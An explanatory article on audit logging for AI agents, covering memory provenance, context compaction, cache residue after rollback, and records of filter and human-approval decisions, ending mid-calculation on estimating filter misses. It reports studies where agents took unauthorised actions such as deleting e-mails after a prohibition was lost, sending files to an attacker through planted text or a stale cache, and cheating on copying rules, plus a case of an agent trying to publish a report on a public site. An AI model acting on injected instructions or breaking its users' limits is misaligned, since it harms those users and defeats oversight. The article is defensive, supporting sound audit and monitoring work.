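# Audit Logs for AI Systems: What Records of Memory, Filters and Scores Show, and What They Leave Out

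## What an audit log is and what an AI system can record in one

An audit log is a lasting, time-ordered record of what a computer system did, which its operator keeps so that someone else can review it later. Each entry records an event with its time, its source, and either its content or a pointer to it. Audit logs are much older than AI agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *audit log* gives two definitions, a chronological record of system activities and a record that provides documentary evidence of specific events. NIST's entry *audit trail* is stricter. It requires enough information to reconstruct the sequence of events around an operation from start to result, so a bare list of logins would qualify only as an audit log.

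For an AI system that only answers questions, a list of questions and answers covers much of what needs recording. An AI agent is harder to record because it also runs programs, sends messages and moves money, often over many steps, and its final answer reveals little about those steps. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers analyse the logs of such systems to learn what a model can do and tends to do, or to check whether a test of it worked as intended. Companies consult logs after something has gone wrong, and some laws require them for high-risk systems.

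### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own turns text into more text. It cannot open a file or send an e-mail, and it keeps nothing between calls. Ordinary software, which engineers call the harness, adds these abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness, and lists the harness's jobs as building the prompt, processing the model's answers, calling outside tools and keeping track of state.

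*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) studies the source code of eleven agents, nearly all of them for programming, and defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has roughly 100 lines of code and a single tool, while production systems run to a million lines. An evaluation harness, despite the similar name, is different software that tests a finished agent on a set of tasks.

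The division between harness and model matters for auditing because the harness writes most of the log. A programmer can read the harness's code, unlike a model's weights, to find out exactly when the harness writes an entry and what goes into it.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) follows a user's request that an agent put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The message first reaches a gateway, which checks whether the sender may talk to the agent. The harness then assembles a prompt from what the model will need, such as the chat history, the user's location from memory and descriptions of the weather and spreadsheet tools. If the text the model returns contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the list of messages and sends the list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that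 the task is complete or the harness reaches a limit on steps, and then the agent replies through the gateway.

A run is one such execution, from first input to last action. The transcript is the full text of a run. It consists of the inputs, the reasoning text that the model writes before it acts, the tool calls and their results. Users often see only part of it.

An agent's memory carries information from one run to the next. In the agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, memory consists of text files, some for lasting lessons and some for the day's notes, and the harness copies relevant passages from them into later prompts. A single run can also outgrow the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. The harness then replaces older parts of the run with a shorter summary, which is called compaction. Both memory and these summaries can preserve mistakes.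 For example, a faulty tool result, or a sentence that an attacker planted in a web page, may end up in memory and influence what the agent does long afterwards. Pirch and colleagues therefore want memory to include the provenance, or recorded origin, of each piece of content.

The last part is the filters, which screen inputs before they reach the model or outputs before they leave the system. A filter may be a fixed rule, a classifier that assigns a score, or a person who has to click "approve".

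### Where the entries come from

Software can log an event at each of these parts. The table draws mainly on *inspect_ai.event*, the reference page for event types in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models. The gateway row follows Pirch and colleagues.

| Part | Moment | What the entry can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | A message arrives | The message, and whether the gateway accepted or rejected it |
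| Model | The harness calls the model | Model name, full input, available tools, settings, output, errors, number of retries |
| Tool | The harness runs a tool | Function name, arguments, result, error |
| Memory and other state | Stored data change | A list of the changes |
| Filter or approver | A planned tool call awaits a decision | The planned call, the approver's name, the decision (approve, modify, reject, escalate or terminate), an optional explanation |
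| Scorer | A grader rates the work | The score, the target answer, and whether the score is final or intermediate |

Minor details of such a schema can determine what an auditor can establish. When an agent runs a command in Inspect's sandbox, a closed-off environment for running code, the event records at most 100 lines of the command's output, so an accurate entry can still omit a line the auditor needs.

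What a log captures also depends on where the logging code runs. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and describes two approaches. Most developers build logging into the harness, for instance by wrapping each function to record its arguments and return value. A smaller group intercepts traffic at the agent's boundary. One such tool, AgentSight, monitors encrypted connections and the operating system's kernel from outside the agent. Logging in the harness records which step of which task an action belonged to, but misses anything that happens outside the instrumented code. Monitoring from outside shows which files and connections were actually changed or opened, but someone then has to work out which step was responsible. Few of the surveyed systems combine the two. Logs are also weak on exchanges between agents, because a record of what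 each agent did does not by itself show who handed which task to whom.

*Scaling Managed Agents* describes how engineers at the AI company Anthropic ran into the placement problem. They first put the harness, the log and the agent's working environment in one container, a self-contained software unit on a server. If the container failed, the log was lost too. The engineers could watch a live stream of events, but a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same in it. They then moved the log out of the container. In the newer design, the harness writes each event to a separate append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. After a crash, a replacement harness can resume from the last event. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes this log as holding every model call, tool call and result, so that an engineer can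 reconstruct a whole run from it.

Anthropic explicitly distinguishes that log from the context window. Compaction removes messages from the window, and they can be recovered only if the system has stored them elsewhere. An auditor who receives the final prompt of a long run may therefore be reading the model's own summary of its earlier work.

### Debugging traces and explanations

To find bugs and slow spots, developers also record what their systems do. These records, called traces, look much like audit logs, and the same software often produces both. The difference is that developers may discard most traces. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, a guide from a widely used open-source tracing project, notes that high-volume systems commonly keep 1% of traces or fewer, and that such a small sample can represent the rest very accurately. It can show how long a typical request takes, but it is nearly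 useless for investigating one disputed payment. If a system keeps a random 1% of traces, there is a 99% chance that the payment's trace is missing.

A better method, tail sampling, waits until traces are complete and then chooses which to keep by their contents, for example by keeping all those with an error. This helps only partly, because an agent can do the wrong thing without producing an error. OpenTelemetry advises against sampling where regulation prohibits dropping data and the operator has no low-cost storage for the data left out of the sample.

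Traces may also be short-lived. Pirch and colleagues class the log files of the agents they studied as temporary data that the system can delete at the end of a loop. An audit log has to last as long as anyone might have reason to ask about the run.

An explanation is different again because it gives the reason for an action. Wang and colleagues found that existing logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs, timings and context, but fewer keep reasoning or the permissions an agent acted under. When the reasoning is missing, later analysis can only infer it. Watson, a system in their survey, constructs candidate reasoning from an agent's visible inputs and outputs, so the result is a hypothesis rather than a record. Recorded reasoning text is better evidence, but the model produced that text too, and finding out whether it influenced the action requires a separate test.

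Logs more often have simpler gaps. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) divides a log into inputs, execution and outputs, and identifies missing context as the most common obstacle to analysis, where the log omits the instructions, the actions or the outcome.

### From flight recorders to robots

The best-known precursor of such logs is the flight recorder. Larger aircraft began to carry one in 1958, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). Early recorders captured navigation data, the positions of the aircraft's control surfaces and how the pilots moved the controls. Modern recorders capture more than 1,000 parameters.

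The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed the same for robots in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). The paper argues that robots and autonomous systems should continuously record sensor data and relevant internal status, and that such a recorder would be critical to discovering how and why a robot caused an accident. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) goes further and argues that if the box recorded the internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning just before an accident, an investigator could discover "exactly why" the robot had decided wrongly.

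That hope was reasonable for the machine it concerned, a robot with an "ethical governor", a separate component for ethical decisions whose states a recorder could capture. It does not apply to language models, because their internal states are very large sets of numbers, and even a complete copy would not amount to a reason that a person could read.

The 2022 draft standard is more modest. Decisions should be recorded "ideally with the reasons", but the field for reasons is optional. The standard also requires data to flow only from robot to recorder, so that recording cannot affect behaviour. Many AI agents break this rule. Winfield and colleagues concede in a footnote that a robot would violate it by consulting its own recorder to answer "Why did you just do that?" In Anthropic's design, the model can fetch earlier events from the session log. There are good engineering reasons for this,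 but it makes the log part of the system under investigation. The robot recorder has a different limitation, since it overwrites its oldest records once its storage is full.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) sets out the three questions that accident investigators work from: what happened, why it happened, and how to prevent it from happening again. Recorder data are only one source for the answers, alongside interviews, maintenance procedures and company documents. For an AI system's audit log, the question of prevention must wait until after the audit. The audit must also ask explicitly whether the record can be trusted, which the aviation list leaves implicit, because most of the agents that Pirch and colleagues looked at keep a simple log file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite.

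There are three questions to ask about an audit log: what happened, whether the record is true and complete, and why it happened. Answering one doesn't answer the others, which is easy to forget when the log is long and detailed.

### A refund in five lines

In this invented example, a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. On Monday the agent reads an e-mail whose sender claims that a manager has approved refunds of up to 900 euros, and it stores the claim in memory without the source. On Thursday a new run retrieves the entry, and the agent plans a refund. A filter blocks any refund that scores 0.50 or more. This one scores 0.42, so the agent pays it.

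```
1  Mon 09:14:02  run 101  INPUT   e-mail: "manager approved refunds up to 900 euros"
2  Mon 09:14:09  run 101  MEMORY  write: "refunds up to 900 euros approved"; source: none
3  Thu 15:40:31  run 245  MEMORY  read: "refunds up to 900 euros approved"
4  Thu 15:40:36  run 245  FILTER  refund 900 euros; score 0.42; threshold 0.50; allow
5  Thu 15:40:38  run 245  TOOL    pay_refund(900 euros); result: paid
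```

A reader who takes these lines at face value knows that:

- an e-mail with this claim arrived on Monday, and seven seconds later the same run stored almost the same words, with no source attached;
- the run on Thursday retrieved those words before the filter checked the refund;
- the filter's score was below the threshold then in force, so the refund went through;
- the payment tool reported success.

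The reader does not know:

- whether any manager approved anything. Line 1 is evidence that the e-mail contained the claim, and no evidence that the claim is true.
- whether the memory entry came from the e-mail. The timing and the wording make it very likely, but no field connects line 2 to line 1.
- whether 900 euros reached anyone's account, for which the bank's records are the better source.
- whether these five lines are all there was, and whether they still read as they did on the day. If a supervisor approved the refund by telephone on Wednesday, or another program edited the memory file, the log would look just the same.
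- what 0.42 measures. It need not mean a 42% chance of fraud, and the line gives no hint of how often refunds with that score turn out to be bad ones.
- whether the memory entry caused the payment. It came first and it mentions the same sum, but the agent might have paid 900 euros without it, for instance because the customer had returned goods worth that much.

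## Recording changes to memory and other stored state

In the refund example, a claim passed from an e-mail into the prompt, then into memory, and three days later from memory into a new prompt. A log of messages and tool calls would contain the e-mail and the payment but neither of the steps in between. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call such steps state transfers. They argue that many failures of long-running agents happen at these transfers, and that the harness should record each one.

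### Where state lives and how it moves

An agent's state is spread over five places:

- The working context is the text in the model's current prompt, including instructions, retrieved memories and recent tool results.
- The session history is the full transcript of the run, which the harness keeps outside the prompt.
- Persistent memory carries entries from one run to the next.
- The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as files, web pages or a customer's account.
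- The inference server, which runs the model, keeps a cache of numbers it has already computed from the prompt. Shah and Kathrotia count the cache as part of the working context, but it can fall out of step with the text.

The harness also needs a separate store that the agent cannot write to, for keeping the log and the approvals in force.

Shah and Kathrotia distinguish eight transfers and three ways a transfer can fail. It can admit unchecked content, rewrite content and lose part of it, or restore an earlier state incompletely. The table summarizes their list.

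| Transfer | What moves | Typical failure | Fields worth recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Tool results, pages and files enter the prompt | Planted instructions enter unchecked | Source, trust and sensitivity labels, hash of the content, the tool call that produced it |
| Context assembly | Rule files, tool descriptions and memories enter the prompt | Conflicting or irrelevant memories enter unchecked | Hashes of everything loaded, the decision to admit each memory |
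| Compaction | A summary replaces older turns | Constraints and identifiers disappear | Constraints and identifiers before and after, pointer to the full transcript |
| Memory write | Text from the run enters memory | Unverified claims enter memory | Source passages, writer, authority label, result of any check |
| Consolidation | A model merges and rewrites memories | Sources disappear, outdated entries survive | Source entries, authority label, entries replaced or revoked |
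| Action | A tool call changes the environment | Unauthorised side effects | Tool, arguments, origin of the inputs, approval and how often the agent has used it, time |
| Rollback | An earlier state replaces the current one | Some stores go back and others do not | Snapshot numbers for files, transcript and memory, cache number, effects already committed |
| Delegation | A task and part of the state pass to another agent | Faults spread to the other agent | Task, inputs and their labels, permissions passed on, result returned |

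A hash is a short value computed from content, and two copies with the same hash are almost certainly identical. A record can use a hash to identify a long document without containing it.

The harness has to keep source labels separate from the text because the prompt doesn't keep sources apart. All four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested feed trusted and untrusted text into one shared prompt. The harness also can't rely on statements in a text about where it came from. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which planting one line of text made a simple provenance check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have caught. Because the harness makes the tool call, it can attach the source label itself when the result comes back.

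If a record of context assembly lists a rule file, the model received the rules, but the software may not have enforced any of them. Another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite found that 84–96% of the security rules in agents' instruction files had no matching control in the harness.

### Rebuilding the state at a given moment

Suppose a shop's AI agent has a memory entry that limits refunds to 200 euros. On Monday the agent changes the limit to 900, on Thursday it refunds 900 euros, and on Friday an employee changes the limit back to 200. An auditor who checks the memory a week later finds 200, so the refund looks like a breach. A log of the agent's outputs contains the refund and perhaps a remark about a limit, so the auditor has to guess what was in memory at the time. An append-only journal of changes contains three entries: set to 200, set to 900, set to 200. The auditor can apply the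 first two in order to find that the limit on Thursday was 900.

Programmers call this event sourcing. If S₀ is the initial state and eₙ is the n-th event, then

Sₙ = f(Sₙ₋₁, eₙ),

where f is a fixed rule for applying one event. Anyone who has the initial state, the events and the rule can compute the state after any event.

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, software that runs agents on this principle. Each event has an identifier, a type, its content, the component or person responsible for it, a time, and a pointer to the event that triggered it. Every object the agent creates also carries the name of the component that created it. In a demonstration where the agent researches three companies for an investor, the log has 671 events, and a reader can trace a claim in the final memo back to a model call and a document. The pointer identifies the event that set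 a component running, but it doesn't show that a particular document influenced the model.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so calling it again to rebuild the state could produce a different result from the original. ActiveGraph therefore stores each model response under a hash of the complete request and reads it back when it rebuilds the state.

*L3M* (2026), another log-based design, makes the prompt a pure function of the log. An auditor can then recompute the text the model received at any step, provided the operator has also kept the version of the harness that turned events into prompts. OpenHands, a widely used open-source coding agent, handles compaction in a similar way. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the harness stores each compaction as a new event, which contains a summary and identifies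 the events to leave out. The harness applies that event when it builds the prompt but keeps the original events in the log, so an auditor can read both the full history and the shortened one the model worked from.

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing long-term memory systems often keep no accessible copy of a memory's earlier version after overwriting or merging it. The system it presents logs an event and saves a snapshot of the whole memory at every write, which takes more storage but avoids replaying the log from the start. Some commercial services now keep a history too. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, an operator can see which agent and session a memory came from, return to an earlier version, or redact content from the history. Knowing the session narrows the search for a memory's source, but someone still has to find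 out which of the many texts in that session the memory was based on.

A journal can rebuild only the state whose changes pass through it. If another program edits a memory file directly, the rebuilt state will be wrong. *How do you reconstruct what an agent knew when it decided?*, a page by Akka, which sells such journals, therefore overstates what they can do when it promises an exact reconstruction, "including the parts nobody thought to log". The agent's own account can also be mistaken. *ESAA* (2026), which applies event sourcing to coding agents, warns of "state drift", where an agent treats a bug as fixed although the real system is unchanged. Its design rebuilds the project's state from the log and verifies it with hashes.

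### What compaction drops

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model no longer receives anything a compaction summary leaves out. This can matter a great deal when the omitted text is an instruction about what the agent must not do.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest e-mails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted e-mails in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted e-mails in 28 of those, compared with 2 of the 25 in which the instruction survived. When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted e-mails in 13 sessions.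 A model may therefore break a rule even when the log shows that the rule was in its prompt.

In a broader test, the same researchers inserted constraints into histories of about 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and had a model judge whether each constraint remained after compaction. The compaction methods kept 17% of the constraints on average. The best performer, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. In a separate test with 126 naturally occurring constraints from software projects, no method kept more than 28.6%.

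The 17% was measured under hard conditions and is a poor estimate for current products. The constraint usually appeared only once, at the start, many of the histories were separate conversations joined together, and most of the summarising models were open-weight. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions with 269 user constraints and found that the next summary kept 81% of them, or about 75% when a second model did the judging.

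The kinds of instructions lost are more worrying than the overall rate. Summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about which features to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone and 35.9% of those about how to work. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent can work out what it was building from its own files, but that a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

The losses also accumulate. In another test, agents had to recreate a program under three rules: no copying, no internet access, and an original implementation. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, although the summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. Models differed widely, with GPT-5.3-Codex losing 2.73 rules per compaction and Claude Opus 4.6 losing 0.51.

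In these runs the cheating began before the first compaction, so the missing rules cannot explain why it started. Salle and colleagues raise the possibility that the cheating led to the omission, since an agent already breaking a rule has little incentive to repeat it in a summary.

A good compaction record needs a list of constraints to check the summary against. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model extract constraints from the user's messages, keep them in a separate list and append the list to each summary. This preserved 90–95% of the constraints. Software can check whether a summary contains an exact order number, but a summary may paraphrase a constraint, so a model has to judge whether the meaning survived. Shah and Kathrotia recommend also keeping the judging model's prompt and answer so an auditor can review the judgment.

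Some summaries are unreadable. OpenAI's server-side compaction returns an encrypted item that its documentation calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". According to a passage from the documentation that a user quotes in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, one version keeps all user messages word for word and encrypts the rest. That protects the user's instructions from this kind of loss, but even an auditor with the full original transcript cannot check what the model retained of its own earlier work and the tool results.

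### How a memory loses its source

Memory systems usually have a model pick out what seems worth keeping from a conversation and rewrite it as short entries, rather than storing the conversation verbatim. The source of a claim can be lost in the process. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the term "authority collapse" for when a claim is kept without the limits on how the agent may use it. For example, "a third party reports that the user lives in Seattle" becomes "the user lives in Seattle".

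To measure this, they wrote 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contain the same claim, but in one the user states it and in the other it comes from a source that cannot speak for the user, such as a tool result. They then combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them adapted from widely used systems, with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one claim gained authority that its source did not have. The other combination stored none of the 350 unauthorised claims.

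The count of 48 overstates how often the problem occurs, because a single case was enough for inclusion. On average, the systems gave too much authority to 17.8% of the unauthorised claims, stored 8.2% with their limits intact and didn't store the other 74.0%. Of the unauthorised claims they did store, about two-thirds lost their limits.

Zhan and colleagues then gave models the stored claims and a task that depended on them. Without any trace of the source, the models took the forbidden action in 50.3% of the unauthorised cases and the same action in 49.4% of the cases where the user had authorised it, so they effectively could not tell the two apart. Mentioning the source in the memory's wording reduced forbidden actions only to 40.5%. A separate label for the claim's authority reduced them to 5.8%, and using both reduced them to 2.7%. In a complete system in which a model assigned the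 labels, forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, and the agent completed as many authorised tasks as before.

The line "source: none" in the refund log is a case of authority collapse. With identifiers and labels, the log would look like this:

```
1  Mon 09:14:02  run 101  INPUT   item e1: external e-mail; label: unendorsed;
                                  "manager approved refunds up to 900 euros"
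2  Mon 09:14:09  run 101  MEMORY  write m7: "refunds up to 900 euros approved";
                                  source: e1; label: unendorsed
3  Thu 15:40:31  run 245  MEMORY  read m7; source: e1; label: unendorsed
4  Thu 15:40:36  run 245  FILTER  refund 900 euros; in prompt: m7;
                                  score 0.42; threshold 0.50; allow
5  Thu 15:40:38  run 245  TOOL    pay_refund(900 euros); in prompt: m7; result: paid
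```

With this field, an auditor can trace the payment through m7 back to e1 instead of inferring where the memory came from. Once the shop discovers that the e-mail was fraudulent, it can search forwards from e1 to find every other memory and payment that the e-mail may have affected. The harness could also have stopped the payment by checking this field, because the only support for a 900-euro limit was labelled "unendorsed".

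The new fields still don't show whether a manager approved anything. Nor does "in prompt: m7" show that the model relied on the memory.

The source field can itself be wrong. The harness can record what was in the prompt when the agent wrote m7, but not which part the model drew on. Zhan and colleagues had a model choose the message that best supported each memory, and the resulting labels agreed with the reference labels for 98.7% of 4,453 memories. Despite this good accuracy, the source is still an inference, and the log should mark it as one. The cautious alternative is to treat everything in the prompt as a possible source and apply the most restrictive label. When Zhan and colleagues tried this, forbidden actions fell to 5.1%, but mainly because the agent did almost nothing, including what it was authorised to do.

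### Deleted text that survives in the cache

Rollback is meant to return an agent to an earlier state, for instance after a user rejects a plan. This requires restoring all stored state, but rollback often misses some of it. Su and colleagues note that the rewind function in Google's Agent Development Kit restores the session but not user-level data or external systems. Some effects, such as a sent e-mail, can't be undone, so a rollback record should list them.

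The inference server's cache is harder to inspect. As a model reads a prompt, it computes numbers called keys and values for each token and uses them when it processes later tokens. Servers often store these numbers in a key-value (KV) cache so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation each turn. If an application deletes a rejected plan from the transcript but keeps using the old cache, the model still uses numbers computed partly from the deleted text.

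Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested whether an old cache can still affect an agent after the transcript has been cleaned. The agent had to send a sensitive file to an approved recipient, but a rejected branch of the conversation had named an attacker's address instead. They tested 63 cases, combining seven open-weight models, three routes for the attacker's text (a retrieved document, a tool result and a user message) and three strengths of wording. In each case, they gave the model the same new tokens twice, once with the old cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the cleaned transcript. The file went to the attacker in 25 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. The attacker's address was absent from the request in all 63 cases.

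Zhang and Yang also checked whether the length of the old cache alone could have caused the difference. They replaced the attacker's words in the rejected branch with the same number of neutral tokens, and all 25 failures disappeared. Before the replacement, two models had failed in all nine of their cases, one in six cases, one in a single case, and three in none.

Even a log with the full text of every request and response in these cases would not show an auditor why the recipient changed. Zhang and Yang also tested a proper rollback function in LangGraph, a common framework for building agents. They confirmed that the stored conversation had returned to its earlier state, but the file still went to the attacker in 25 of 45 cases.

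The fault occurs only in applications that keep a session's cache after deleting text. Many servers look up cached material by matching the exact text of the new request, and these are not affected. Zhang and Yang list the status of commercial services that hide their caches as unknown. Shah and Kathrotia propose that each rollback record link the restored snapshot to a cache number, or carry a flag if the provider doesn't reveal one. If the record is flagged, the harness can resend the whole prompt without using any state on the server.

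### Do transfer records help in practice?

Shah and Kathrotia built a Python version of their record-keeping layer and tested it on 240 multi-step runs. Half were harmless, and the other half contained faults of six kinds, with 20 runs each:

- planted instructions with a forged source
- constraints lost in compaction
- authority collapse in memory
- reuse of an old approval after a rollback
- a rollback that left the old cache in place
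- violations of permission or trust limits involving a sub-agent

They then traced each failure backwards through the records to see whether this led to the exact step where the fault had entered.

| Records available | Correct step found (120 faulty runs) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary trace in OpenTelemetry's format for generative AI | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% |
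| Transfer records, only checks that need no model | 91.7% |
| Transfer records without the origin of each passage | 48.3% |
| Transfer records without approvals and cache numbers | 65.0% |
| Transfer records without before-and-after comparisons of rewritten text | 83.3% |

The full records also led to no false alarms on the harmless runs. The ordinary trace led to false alarms on 35% of them, because permitted actions looked suspicious without a lasting record of approvals.

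Shah and Kathrotia injected the very types of fault that their schema was built to catch, which makes the jump to 98.3% less impressive. A log of tool calls has no entry for compaction, so it could hardly identify a compaction as the faulty step. The experiment shows that the schema's fields are enough to locate these faults, but not how many failures in real use are of these kinds. An agent can also fail by reasoning badly from a correct state. Shah and Kathrotia call for broader tests on live systems. The results with fields removed are more useful to someone designing a log. Losing the origin of each passage did the most damage by far, which suggests that an operator who can add only one field should add that one.

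Time and storage are weak reasons for leaving the records out. Writing one took a median of 12 to 22 microseconds for seven of the transfers and 82 microseconds for compaction, not counting any checks by a model. The average record was 524 bytes, because it holds hashes and pointers instead of full text. A run with a thousand transfers adds about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would add about half a terabyte daily.

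Keeping the content as well takes more space, but the amount is still manageable for text. Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues measured OpenHands on 433 coding conversations with 39,870 events, and the median conversation took up 380 kilobytes. Saving an event took 0.2 milliseconds and rebuilding a whole conversation took 4.1 milliseconds, while a single call to a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds. Screenshots need much more space. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, Shah and Kathrotia estimate hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes per thousand transfers, and the harness can't fetch an old screen again once the page has changed.

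The storage time may be a bigger burden than the volume. A pointer from a memory to its source is useless once the source is gone, so Shah and Kathrotia want the operator to keep the original passages for as long as the memory exists. The shop would have to keep Monday's e-mail until someone deletes m7, which could be years later.

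## Recording filter decisions and human approvals

The 900-euro refund went through because a filter gave it a score of 0.42 and the threshold was 0.50. The log entry for that decision omits which version of the filter was running, what information it received and who could have overruled it. A block needs an even fuller entry, because the agent usually carries on afterwards. In a second invented example, the shop's agent plans another refund on Friday:

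```
1  Fri 10:02:11  run 251  FILTER    f31: pay_refund(900 euros, order 5520);
                                    refund-check v14; input: planned call, user messages;
                                    score 0.61; threshold 0.50; block;
                                    override: shift manager
2  Fri 10:02:14  run 251  FILTER    f32: same call as f31; score 0.61; block
3  Fri 10:02:20  run 251  APPROVAL  a9: request to shift manager; for: f31;
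                                    shown: amount, order number
4  Fri 10:02:23  run 251  APPROVAL  a9: user 17 clicked "approve"; uses allowed: 1
5  Fri 10:02:24  run 251  TOOL      pay_refund(900 euros, order 5520);
                                    approval: a9; result: paid
```

Both blocks concerned the same refund by the agent, which the shop paid 13 seconds after the first block. An auditor who only counts blocks would wrongly conclude that two refunds were prevented.

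### What the entry should contain

A filter often receives much less than the full transcript. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether the company's coding agent may take an action without asking the user. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes these so that neither the agent's arguments nor text planted in a tool result can sway the decision. But when the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked that name up or invented it. An auditor with the full transcript has information the filter didn't receive, so the log entry should identify the filter's input.

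That input also depends on where the filter sits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar assistant that reads an invitation containing a planted request to e-mail salary data to an outside address. A check at the e-mail service receives a valid credential and an external recipient, but no sign that the request came from an invitation. A check in the harness can consider the request's origin if the harness tracks where content came from.

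The entry also needs the filter's version, which for a model-based filter includes the policy in its prompt as well as the model's name. The prompt of Anthropic's classifier has slots where users can define what to trust, block and exempt, so the same model can apply different policies in two companies. The classifier also has a quick first stage that errs towards blocking and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage reduced wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4% of real traffic, but raised the share of missed dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%. If the log contains only the final "allow", an auditor can't find the actions that the first stage flagged and the second cleared, which are among the most useful to review.

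Filters made of fixed rules are easier to audit. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a filter that checks each tool call against rules written in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. They replayed the filter's journal and reproduced all 7,720 original decisions.

Logs need a separate field for the reason behind each recorded decision, because some blocks result from faults. LEANGUARD stopped 1,702 calls in these tests, 72 of them because of faults in the software that connects it to the test environment. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, earlier versions of Claude Code logged a failed permission prompt as a rejection by the user. Newer versions log it as "config", but that label also covers company policy, personal settings and tools that are always allowed, and the event doesn't show which applied. OpenAI's Codex also distinguishes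 decisions made by configuration from those made by the user, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026).

A filter may also change a call instead of blocking it. Anthropic's documentation warns that the parameters in the decision event can differ from those the call used when it ran, so an auditor needs both versions.

Some products deliberately leave content out of their audit records. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance*, the documentation for a platform that connects agents, states that the records never include tool arguments or prompts, which keeps out customers' personal data. An auditor can see that the platform refused someone a tool, but not how the agent would have used it. The platform also logs refusals as warnings but permissions only at the "debug" level. If an operator switches off debug output, the log omits the permissions and the access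 rights they were based on. An allowed call that ran still has an entry, because the platform logs every finished tool call separately.

### What the agent did next

Sankar and colleagues measured what agents do after a filter blocks a call, using five small and mid-sized Qwen models on simulated customer-service tasks. When the filter reported only that the call had not run, it blocked 983 calls but only 620 distinct actions, because agents often repeated blocked actions. When the filter also returned the broken rule and a hint, it blocked 719 calls and 526 distinct actions. Counting block events would therefore overstate the number of distinct blocked actions by 59% in the first case and 37% in the second.

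Few denied actions ended in a proper completion, where the agent met the missing requirement and the filter then allowed the action. The rate was 5.5% without the explanation and 9.1% with it. These low rates aren't necessarily bad, since the denied actions included some that no agent should have completed.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a denial. When Anthropic's filter blocks an action, it returns the reason and instructs the agent to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software hands over to the user, or ends the run if no user is available.

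When an agent's original plan fails, the alternative it tries can be worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The filter blocked that attempt. Someone who reads only the record of the block will not learn that a failed upload led to it.

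For these reasons, a filter event needs links to later steps. Claude Code gives every tool call an identifier that connects the permission decision to the result. But a retry gets a new identifier, so an auditor has to match it to the earlier blocked call by comparing their contents. The log includes those contents only if the operator has turned on detailed logging. The harness could automatically add a field like "same call as f31" when the two calls are identical. If the agent has changed the call, a person or a model has to judge whether it is still the same attempt.

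### What blocked requests can't show

An operator can review blocked requests to find out how often the filter was wrong to block. Blocked requests contain no information about the dangerous requests the filter missed, which look like any other allowed requests in the log.

Frequent denials don't by themselves show that a filter is stopping harmful actions. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a denial, and calls this evidence that the filter is "doing real work". False alarms alone could produce that figure. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate from Anthropic's earlier test, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block, if the errors are independent.

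To estimate the misses, someone has to review a random sample of the requests the filter allowed. Suppose a filter handles 1,000,000 requests and blocks 2,000, and reviewers find that 1,400 of the blocks were right. They then read a random sample of 10,000 allowed requests and find 3 that the filter should have blocked.

- Unblocked requests: 1,000,000 − 2,000 = 998,000
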